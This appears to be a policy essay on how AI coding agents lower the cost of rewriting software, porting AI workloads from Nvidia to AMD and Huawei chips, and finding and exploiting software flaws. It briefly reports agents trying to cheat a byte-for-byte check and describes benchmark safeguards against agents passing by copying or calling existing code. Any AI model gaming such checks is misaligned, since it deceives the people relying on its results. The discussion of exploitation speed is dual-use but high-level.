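In May, *ProgramBench* (2026) tested nine models on a harder version of the job. It gave them a finished program and its documentation, and asked them to write new source code for a program that behaved identically. No model fully solved any task, although some passed many more tests than others. Much stronger models came out over the following months, so the result mainly shows what models could do in the spring.

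A copy of the original program would pass every behavioural test in these tasks, so the organisers had to inspect how each agent got its answer. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which forbid agents to look up the original source code, install the original program or put a new wrapper around it. An automatic judge disqualifies offenders, and the organisers threaten to post their logs on an online "wall of shame".

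By October, people were rebuilding commercial software. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office appeared within a few days of one another. Both suites ordinarily cost hundreds of dollars a year. "Mostly functional" is a journalist's description, not a measured pass rate. The clones may be enough for many home users, but an office that exchanges complicated documents with clients would soon notice missing features.

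### Video games from the finished program

Fans of old video games reconstruct the games' source code to run them on new machines, to modify them, or for the challenge. The usual goal is *matching decompilation*, which means producing source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. Agents can work towards that unsupervised for hours, since comparing the bytes gives a clear pass or fail.

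Willison reproduces a chart for the game *Snowboard Kids 2* on which the share of matching code rose from 20% to 25% between 3 September and 17 November 2025, then reached 45% by 2 December. The later rate was about twenty times the earlier one. The developer had begun to run Claude unattended, starting with the simplest functions (the small units into which programmers divide code). This order makes the speedup look larger than it would across all the code, because the hard functions were still to come.

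Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the developer Maurice Heumann rebuilt a much larger game, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009), in three months. His agents used more than 500 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. He reported that the game was fully playable, with 99% of its functions present and 83% matching the original. After the first month, the code ran but did the wrong things. Heumann added a byte-for-byte check, which the agents at first tried to cheat.

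He put the cost at about €1,200 through subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. This gap matters more to a policy reviewer's cost estimates than most differences between models. A hobbyist could afford the first price, but hardly anyone would pay the second for an old game. The lower price also depends on how much use AI companies allow their subscribers, which they can change at any time.

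Comparing these months with the years that volunteers used to need is a little unfair to the volunteers. TechSpot points out that many of the games in the headlines already had five or six years of human work behind them, and that AI was largely completing the final part. Better tools had also helped. But such projects tended to stall permanently in that final part.

The hobby's main website, decomp.dev, opened in 2024 to track the progress of each project and encourage contributors, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. In October 2026, it announced that it was closing its public index. Its operator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game had historically taken several active contributors years. Koebler quotes Encounter as saying that "anyone with an AI subscription" could now make a port that worked at a basic level. Encounter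 added that AI did speed up good work when people guided and reviewed it, but complained that opportunists were rushing out barely functional versions of games that others were still decompiling with care.

### Secrecy and licences

A company that distributes a program can no longer rely on the time it takes to recover the source code to keep that code secret. It can still keep the program on its own servers, where customers see only how it behaves and an imitator can't check a rewrite byte for byte against the original. The company also still has copyright, though Koebler describes many of the clones as in a copyright grey zone.

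AI developers lose less than it may seem. Agents can imitate the software around a model, but the model itself consists of billions of numbers produced by training, which rewriting can't reproduce. Someone who clones a chatbot's application still needs a model behind it.

Open-source licences are more exposed. Some, known as *copyleft* licences, let anyone use and change the code, provided that those who distribute a changed version also publish its source code. A company could always avoid this condition by writing its own version from scratch, but the condition had force because that usually cost more than complying. In March 2026, Willison (2026) asked whether coding agents could relicense open-source software through a "clean room" implementation.

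In a traditional clean room, programmers who have never seen the original write a replacement from a description of what it does, so nobody can accuse them of copying. Carlini calls his compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. But a language model may have been trained on the original, and GCC's source code has been public for decades. A user would find it very hard to prove that none of the original carried over into the rewrite. The licence's protection therefore depends more on how courts rule on such rewrites than on how much the rewrites cost.

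Big companies can rely on courts more easily than small ones. Koebler reports that small game developers regularly see AI clones of their work, made without anyone looking at the original code. These developers had probably never thought of the labour of copying a game as their protection.

Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, also come with licences that forbid certain uses. Users can't get round those terms by writing new software, because they would still need another model to replace the licensed one.

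### The Pentagon replaces Claude

A supplier can also impose terms on customers who cannot easily leave. Suppose a restriction costs a customer $3 million and moving to a supplier without it would cost $10 million. The customer will accept the restriction. If agents cut the cost of moving to $2 million, the customer will leave, even though the contract hasn't changed.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how strong such leverage is. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to transfer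 its services to another provider, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

An official had conceded beforehand, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. A few days later, a senior official acknowledged in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

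Forecasts of how long the replacement would take varied widely. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that merely starting to move away from the products in use in the Iran war would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Reuters, carried by Air Force Times, 2026).

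The Pentagon finished sooner than that. By 10 September its research chief, Emil Michael, put the transition at about 90% complete and said that work on Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform run by Palantir, had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reported that the military had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

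The whole move took a little over seven months. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that this was more than a month past Hegseth's deadline and that nobody had explained the delay. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

The courts disagreed about the blacklisting but did not prevent the switch. In August a federal judge in California struck it down but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld a parallel blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

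Dependence on Claude gave Anthropic time, but not enough leverage to make the Pentagon accept its terms. The government allowed six months instead of cutting Claude off at once, and the military went on using it in a war after declaring Anthropic a security risk. Some staff delayed, and one agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. But the Pentagon saw the restrictions as letting a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", in the words of its statement in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and a customer who sees restrictions that way will leave even if switching is very difficult.

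The dependence also worked against Anthropic. Michael said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how far the military relied on one provider, without an alternative (Fortune, 2026). He later said that this reliance would have been a mistake even without a dispute, and that the priority was to have several models. A supplier that uses its customers' dependence to enforce terms gives them a reason to spend money on ending it, so the tactic may work only once.

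Anthropic's leverage also depended on what its competitors would accept. One of its three main rivals had reportedly already agreed to all lawful uses. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. After a backlash from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added surveillance protections like those Anthropic had wanted. The backlash, rather than the difficulty of switching, restored part of the restriction.

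### The costs outside the code

Someone could reasonably object that translating code was never the main obstacle to leaving a supplier, and the Pentagon's experience supports this. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to replace one model with another. The slow parts were the security reviews, the connections to other systems and users' habits. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there took "months and months and months".

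None of the reports credits AI agents with the move, either. Losing Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, frustrated the Pentagon's developers, and some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The case is therefore good evidence about the other costs of switching and weak evidence about how far agents have reduced them. They differ a good deal in how exposed they are to cheap skilled labour:

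| Cost of leaving | Evidence | Could agents reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | In the study by Wang and colleagues, translations that passed every supplied test failed 8% to 38% of unseen ones | Partly, by comparing the new program with the old one |
| Rebuilding connections and workflows | Air Force Times reports that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and that staff would lose agents they had made | Largely, since the work is digital |
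| Moving data | People close to the dispute expected operators to have to reconfigure the data they fed to the models | Partly, if the agent may see the data |
| Certification | Saunders expected 12 to 18 months; the whole move took about seven | Only the paperwork; officials make the decision |
| Retraining staff | Scientific American describes users who had learned Claude's typical mistakes and would have to learn another model's | Very little |

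Retraining is easy to underestimate. Kahn worried that people would at first keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he was defending his own department's decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That difference is due more to the systems, which did not let the official build agents, than to the models on them.

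Certification differs from the other obstacles because an institution may impose it on itself. If the Pentagon's leaders want a replacement badly enough, they can move it to the front of the queue or accept more risk. A bank that needs an outside regulator's approval can't do that so easily. A supplier's terms are therefore likely to remain mostly effective with customers who need outside approval, and to become ineffective soonest with small firms and individuals. The people rebuilding video games needed no certificate, had no staff to retrain, and could release a version that only half worked.

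## Moving AI work from Nvidia to other chips

Leaving a chip supplier is hard for many of the same reasons as leaving a software supplier. Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's chips. To use another company's chips, they have to rewrite the code that fits a model to the hardware, which few engineers can do well. No regulator created this difficulty, but it made the American export controls on AI chips more effective, because Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's chips also had trouble using other companies' chips.

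### Kernels, CUDA and its rivals

An AI model consists mostly of arithmetic on large grids of numbers. Developers write this arithmetic in a general programming framework, usually PyTorch, as a sequence of operations such as multiplying two grids or adding up each row. The chip needs a kernel for every operation, and different grid sizes or number formats often need different kernels.

A kernel can give the right answer but be too slow to be useful. AI chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from their main memory. A good kernel therefore splits the data into blocks that fit into a small, fast memory inside the chip, and fetches the next block while the chip works on the current one. The best block size and order of work depend on the chip, so code tuned for one design may run slowly on another, or not run at all.

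*CUDA*, Nvidia's platform for this work, includes compilers, tools for finding slow code and libraries of finished kernels. One library, cuBLAS, contains highly tuned routines whose source code Nvidia keeps secret. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has a platform called *ROCm*, and publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) think this openness puts AMD in a better position now that agents write so much code.

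Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, released a platform called *CANN* for its Ascend chips in 2018. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANN Bench* that programmers who use it must explicitly control where data sits in memory, how large each block of data is, and when each of the chip's different calculating units runs. The researchers work for Huawei, so they have no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

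CUDA's lead is also self-reinforcing. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which the leading AI companies run into bottlenecks when they push Nvidia's chips to their limits, and Nvidia then removes those bottlenecks through better software and new chip designs. When a platform has fewer demanding users, its developer learns about fewer bottlenecks.

The export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, the memory those chips use and the machines that make them. A Chinese developer can turn to Huawei instead, but having to abandon years of CUDA code made switching much more expensive than the price of Huawei's chips suggested. Some people also cite this lock-in as a reason to sell China weaker Nvidia chips, because developers who stay on CUDA do nothing to improve CANN, Huawei's equivalent software. If porting becomes cheap, both the controls and this argument for loosening them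 become weaker.

### Claude on AMD's chips

The best-known ports have been to AMD. Its advanced chips come under the same American export rules as Nvidia's, so moving to them doesn't avoid the controls. These ports are still evidence of how much work porting now takes.

In January 2026, a hobbyist reported that Claude Code had moved a program's code from Nvidia's CUDA to AMD's ROCm in 30 minutes, though a hobbyist's program is very different from a model that serves millions of people.

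At an AMD conference in July, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of computing, described a much larger port. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, a single engineer connected a rack of AMD's MI355X chips to Claude and told it to get the machine running. Anthropic had expected a big project, according to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, but the engineer left Claude to work through the weekend. By Monday, a graph showed one of Anthropic's leading models running faster and faster on the new hardware.

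快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic presented to investors in November, ahead of its stock-market listing. By Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to bring a model to a usable speed on the MI355X, compared with 6 to 12 months by the usual methods. Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, with little human intervention. This may be the port that Brown described, since both accounts involve the same chip and two or three days of work.

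A footnote in the presentation limits the result to prompt processing for one Anthropic model. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. This second stage depends much more on memory speed and on how well the software uses the memory. Anthropic's three days did not include this stage or any training. A "usable" speed may also be well below what the same model reaches on Nvidia's chips.

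The figure of 6 to 12 months calls for as much caution, because no second team did the job by hand for comparison. 快科技 describes it as the time that dozens of engineers usually need to adopt a new chip platform. If so, Anthropic compared the adoption of a whole platform with one stage of the work on one model, and the implied speedup of 60 to 120 times is too large. Even a tenfold speedup would be important, though, because it would cut six months to less than three weeks.

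Both companies had something to gain from the story. In July, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its next chips, the MI450 series, and the first gigawatt should arrive in the first half of 2027, according to James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. When Anthropic presented AMD's chips to investors in November, AMD had therefore already agreed to invest in it. A customer that can plausibly leave Nvidia can also bargain for a lower price. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, both treated the port as a possible threat to Nvidia, but the figure they reported came from Anthropic.

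The order is probably better evidence than the presentation. A company wouldn't plan to run gigawatts of chips unless it expected its software to work on them, even if the seller's investment made the deal more attractive.

Claude ported to the MI355X, but the chips on order are MI455Xs, which Shan and colleagues point out use a completely different instruction set and so need their own kernels and tests. Anthropic will have to repeat much of the work. When engineers did all of it, a customer who left Nvidia could expect another large bill with each new generation of chips. If agents can redo the port in days, the customer saves money each time, and over several generations those savings may exceed the saving on the first port.

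AMD is also short of the chips that agents need for testing their code. Shan and colleagues report that the main complaint of AMD's own engineers is a lack of stable clusters for development and testing. Agents make this shortage worse, because an agent has to run its kernels to find out whether they work, and one engineer may have dozens of agents running at once. In July, AMD was adding 2,000 chips for this purpose and planned to add 6,000 more later in the year, which would still leave it with less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its developers.

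Nvidia can use agents too. At a kernel-writing contest in May, SyFI (2026), a group at the University of Washington, entered kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips written entirely by agents using Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. One entry won its category, and the others came second and third in theirs. So agents may improve CUDA as quickly as they improve its rivals. Agents reduce the cost of leaving Nvidia, but they may not close the gap in quality between CUDA and its rivals, and a customer whose software already runs well may see no reason to switch.

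### The price of a working kernel

Companies' accounts leave out the failures, but Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) counted them in *KernelGenBench*, which covered more makes of chip than any earlier benchmark. They asked agents to write kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on each of six platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two companies that stayed anonymous for commercial reasons. The agents wrote the kernels in Triton, a language with compilers for many kinds of chip, and had 30 minutes for each operation.

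A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test, over a range of sizes, number formats and memory layouts. To catch agents that passed by calling a finished kernel written by someone else, the researchers ran each program once as normal and once with the new kernel disabled. If the answers were the same, the new kernel had not produced them.

The table gives results for Claude Code with two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the Chinese GLM-5.0, and for AutoKernel, an agent that specialises in kernels. A speed of 1 means the correct kernels ran, on average, as fast as the platform's standard versions of the same operations.

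| Platform | Claude Code, Opus 4.6: correct | Claude Code, Opus 4.6: speed | Claude Code, GLM-5.0: correct | AutoKernel, GLM-5.0: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 72% | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 65% | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 65% | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 37% | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 65% | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 59% |

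With Opus 4.6, correctness hardly depended on the chip. Its scores ranged from 83% to 96%, and Nvidia's platform did not come first. However, most agents had only one run, and Zang and colleagues put little weight on differences below five points. AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 scored 87% on Nvidia but only 25% on Iluvatar. Testing that agent only on Nvidia would have badly misled anyone who planned to use it elsewhere, while testing it only on Iluvatar would have made the chip look harder to program than it is for a better model.

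Some of the trouble came from the platforms' own software. Moore Threads' system kept rejecting code that mixed integers of two sizes. Iluvatar's lacked features that at least 10 of the 110 operations needed, and its compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent has to work around such faults for every kernel, but the manufacturer could fix them once for everybody.

On Platform A, Claude Code's kernels were usually correct but ran at less than a fifth of the standard speed. The standard versions run on the same chip, so the hardware can't explain the gap. AKO4all, another specialised agent, kept trying to speed up its kernels after they worked. With Opus 4.6, it matched or beat the standard speed on every other platform but reached only 30% of that speed on Platform A.

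Moving away from Nvidia also took more work. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 84 million tokens and took nine hours on the Nvidia tasks. On each of the other five platforms, it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and took 1.67 to 2 times as long.

This work is cheap. The whole study used about 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or $1.33 per million tokens. In a larger test of 210 operations on Nvidia, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 1.45 million tokens, or about $2, for each kernel that worked. AKO4all used 5.2 million, or about $7, so making kernels fast cost more than making them correct. On Platform A, where Claude Code used the most tokens, each correct kernel from the set of 110 cost about $2.40, compared with $1.10 for the same set on Nvidia.

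These prices are rough, because $1.33 is an average over several models and Opus 4.6 probably costs more than most of them. But even a $20 kernel would cost less than an hour of a specialist's time. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since Opus 4.6.

Moving a whole model is harder than the averages suggest. The larger test included 50 operations from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 68% of these right, compared with 92% of the PyTorch operations. All four combinations of agent and model that Zang and colleagues compared failed on 13 of the 50, including some that many modern language models rely on. If a model needed 40 kernels for operations like these and an agent could write 68% of them, about 13 would be missing. The developer would have to write those by hand, find a slower way to do the same calculation, or wait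 for a better agent.

Claude Code got 94% of the 50 cuBLAS operations right, but its versions ran about half as fast as Nvidia's. AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, which tested agents on the company's older MI300X chip, found a related problem. Every agent had the most trouble speeding up kernels that were already in Triton, where the easy gains have often already been made.

The checker made a large difference. Opus 4.6 was correct for 41% of the 210 operations in a single attempt without running the code, and for 57% when the best of five attempts was counted. Claude Code, which let the model run its kernels, read the errors and try again, reached 87%. A developer without access to the target chip would lose most of that improvement.

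### Kernels for Huawei's Ascend

The chipmakers that Zang and colleagues name do not include Huawei, whose Ascend chips are probably harder for agents to work with than AMD's. Earlier Ascend chips organised calculations in a way that was incompatible with software for Nvidia's chips, and agents have seen far less public code for Ascend. In AIKG's *KernelBench Level1 Kernel Generation Success Rate Report*, one kernel-writing tool had four attempts at each of 100 basic operations and succeeded on 97 with CUDA and 75 on Ascend.

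Researchers have reported large improvements since then. Gao and colleagues cite two systems:

- EvoKernel, which keeps a memory of earlier attempts, raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11% to 83%.
- AscendKernelGen raised the share of mid-difficulty tasks on which at least one of ten attempts compiled from 0% to 95.5%. Its developers trained a model on worked examples and on feedback from real Ascend chips.

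The second result is weaker than it looks, because code that compiles may still give wrong answers. Many tasks in AscendKernelGen's own benchmark also used a single fixed input, so a kernel could pass by handling only one grid size. EvoKernel also used its own version of the test. Even so, gains this large suggest that general models failed on Ascend mainly because they lacked examples and practice. That kind of difficulty can disappear quickly, because one team can do the training and share the result with everyone.

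Huawei's CANN Bench should eventually make such claims easier to compare. It covers 53 operations and gives each kernel up to 100 points: 20 if it compiles, 30 for correct answers and 50 for speed. The speed score depends on the kernel's own time *c*, the time *b* of the existing version, and *h*, the shortest time that the chip's hardware could theoretically allow:

speed score = (*b* − *h*) / ((*c* − *h*) + (*b* − *h*))

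Suppose the existing version takes 100 microseconds and the hardware limit is 40. A correct new kernel that also takes 100 microseconds has a speed score of 60/(60 + 60) = 0.5. This earns it 25 of the 50 points for speed, for a total of 75. A correct kernel that takes 200 microseconds has a speed score of 60/(160 + 60), or about 0.27, and a total of 64, so halving the speed lowers the total by only 11 points. A policy reviewer should therefore ask for the running times as well as the score.

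Gao and colleagues published the benchmark without results for any agent and were still preparing its public leaderboard. It is therefore still unclear how well the best current agents write Ascend kernels.

Training also requires more than kernels. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This is the clearest evidence that the software difficulty strengthened the export controls, since a skilled developer failed even with the chips and the manufacturer's help.

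The attempt came before the current generation of agents, but this job may be harder for them than kernels. Leading models train on tens of thousands of chips at once, which have to exchange data fast enough that they don't sit idle. An agent can test a kernel on one chip in moments, but testing a full training system ties up the cluster that the developer is short of. A failure may also appear only some time into the run.

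Huawei is also making it easier to switch from Nvidia in other ways. Its new Ascend 950 supports the style of calculation that CUDA uses, even though this takes up scarce space on the chip. The company has also opened the source code of many parts of CANN, connected it to PyTorch, Triton and vLLM, and set aside tens of thousands of chips for outside developers. The difficulty of switching had made the export controls more effective, but the controls help to reduce it by sending more Chinese work to Ascend, where users find faults for Huawei to fix.

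This process is at an early stage. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Those laboratories may also have to rely on Chinese agents, which trail the best American ones by some months. However, most of Zang's team works at a Beijing institute and evidently had access to Claude.

### Memory and factories

Making code easier to write does not increase the number of chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, roughly 25 times as many. Even at the end of the estimate's range most favourable to Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

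The tightest limit is *high-bandwidth memory*, or HBM. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips on top of one another and placing the stack beside the processor, so that data can move between them very quickly. Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch's estimate of where Huawei will get its memory in 2026 shows how few of its chips can use domestic HBM:

| Ascend chip | Memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
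|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, which Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The stockpile is better established, and Epoch expects it to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

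Fabrication also limits Chinese chips. Controls on chipmaking machines prevent SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, from matching the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. This limit will matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives an advantage in total computing power that shrinks only from about 200 times to about 100 times.

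Better software can help Huawei's users get more of a chip's theoretical speed, but it can't raise the theoretical speed itself. As an invented example, suppose Nvidia's users get 40% of the theoretical speed and Huawei's get 20%. Nvidia's theoretical lead of 25 times would then be 50 times in practice. If agents made CANN as good as CUDA, the practical lead would fall to 25 times. Even if they got Huawei's users to 100%, which nobody achieves, Nvidia would still be ahead by a factor of ten.

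Much of this scarcity depends on law. Factories outside China make plenty of HBM, but Huawei is short of it because governments restrict its sale. Before the restrictions took effect, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks. Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. So slow or weak enforcement can undermine a physical shortage too, though overcoming the shortage still takes a great deal of material. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

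### Friction and scarcity in the export controls

How much the controls relied on porting being difficult depends on what they are meant to prevent. If they are meant to keep China's total computing power well below America's, they never needed porting to be difficult. Effortless porting would let Chinese companies get more out of each chip, but their chips would still be few and weak. They would have less computing power for experiments than American companies and could serve fewer users.

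Chip scarcity alone would not prevent every Chinese laboratory from training a leading model on Chinese chips. Nvidia's 2026 chips are worth about four H100s each, so a cluster of 50,000 of them is equivalent to roughly 200,000 H100s, or a little under a quarter of Huawei's estimated output for the year. A single well-supported laboratory could get that share if the government gave it priority. This would be a strain, because half of Huawei's chips have the slower memory, which suits prompt processing better than training. The unfinished DeepSeek run suggests that software difficulty was much of the obstacle, and agents could remove that difficulty without China importing any more chips.

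Chinese developers remain dependent on CUDA, an American platform, almost entirely because leaving it is expensive and the alternatives are worse. For many kernels, agents have already cut the switching cost to a few dollars. That makes dependence a risky justification for selling weaker Nvidia chips, since the buyers could use them now and move to Huawei's later at little cost.

Prompt processing is likely to move first. Claude ported this stage to AMD's hardware in three days, and Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of its production this year, for the same stage. Large training runs will probably move last. A completed training run on tens of thousands of Ascend chips would be a better reason to reopen the policy than another fast port of a single model. Governments could respond to such a run by tightening controls on memory, chips or access to cloud computing, but they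 have no practical way to make porting difficult again.

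## Finding and exploiting software flaws

If porting becomes easy, a government can still rely on the shortage of chips, but people who defend software have no such second barrier. They have relied on how few people can find a serious flaw, and on how long those people need to turn it into an *exploit*, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow.

### Practices that assume slow attackers

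A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually follows *coordinated disclosure*, telling the maker privately and waiting through a disclosure window, most often 90 days, before publishing the details. If the maker releases a fix sooner, the researcher still gives users time to install it. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, gives them 30 days, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), and Anthropic gives them about 45.

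The 90-day deadline exists because software makers were slow to fix flaws without one, and it has worked well. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws fixed within 90 days and another 238 fixed during a 14-day grace period. Only 60 became public without a fix.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has reported but that hasn't yet been fixed. Over three months the risk is about 3%, which most researchers would accept. If cheap agents raised the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month risk would be 49%. Nobody knows the real rate, since attackers don't report what they find, but defenders do find the same flaws as one another. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that had already been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

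Agents also make early warnings riskier. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would name the affected product, without technical details, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The aim was to help fixes move faster between companies that use each other's code. A product's name was little help to an attacker when a thorough search took a specialist months, but it is more useful if a search costs a few thousand dollars, because the attacker knows which product to search.

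Open-source projects publish their fixes as changes to the code, which anyone can study to learn what was wrong. This did limited harm while few people could turn that knowledge into an exploit.

Many organisations also leave old or obscure systems unrepaired because they expect no expert to examine them. That expectation was often reasonable, but an agent can examine an obscure program as readily as any other. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to plan for a critical flaw in software that they acquired and no longer support.

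### The patch gap

The *patch gap* is the time users take to install a fix after its release. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 a year earlier (reported in IT Brew's *By the numbers*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends repairing the most dangerous of these flaws in as little as three days.

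The timeline below compares an exploit that takes an expert two weeks with one that takes an agent a day, if both start from the published fix:

| Days after the fix | Event | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The maker publishes the fix | No exploit yet | No exploit yet |
| 1 | The agent finishes | No exploit yet | Attacks can begin |
| 3 | A very prompt organisation installs the fix | Never exposed | Exposed for 2 days |
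| 14 | A fairly prompt organisation installs it | Never exposed | Exposed for 13 days |
| 43 | The median organisation installs it | Exposed for 29 days | Exposed for 42 days |

The median organisation's exposure grows by less than half. An organisation that installs fixes within two weeks is affected more, because it used to be safe and is now exposed for nearly two weeks. Faster exploits therefore do the most relative damage to organisations that were already following good advice, and less to those that never install fixes, which were already exposed.

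### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The clearest evidence that machines can find and repair flaws without experts comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems that worked on real projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the code, so they knew what there was to find. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and repairing them, and that the rules prohibited human interaction.

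The seven finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A repair took 45 minutes on average. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Computing cost $359,000 in total, including $82,000 for language models.

DARPA elsewhere gives success rates of 86% and 68%, compared with 77% and 61% in the presentation. The higher rates are out of the 63 challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, while the lower rates are out of 70 flaws. Either way, the rates were much higher than the 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier.

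DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task. That figure counts each team's successes separately, and a success could be a patch or a report as well as a discovery. The total cost divided by the 72 distinct flaws is about $5,000 each. One team working alone would have spent less, because rivals often duplicated each other's work, but it would have missed some flaws. Neither figure includes the labour of building the systems, for which the top three teams won $8.5 million in prizes.

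Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of inspection, but later results suggest that the finalists can find both kinds. DARPA offered them up to $10,000 per project for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This time the teams also dealt with the people who maintain the code, so the work involved human help.

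### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could write full exploits, which the contest had not measured. Its account is weaker evidence than the contest because the company chose the tests and was describing its own product. Carlini and his colleagues gave the model the code of well-known programs on isolated computers and asked it to find flaws. After that request, the model nearly always worked without human help.

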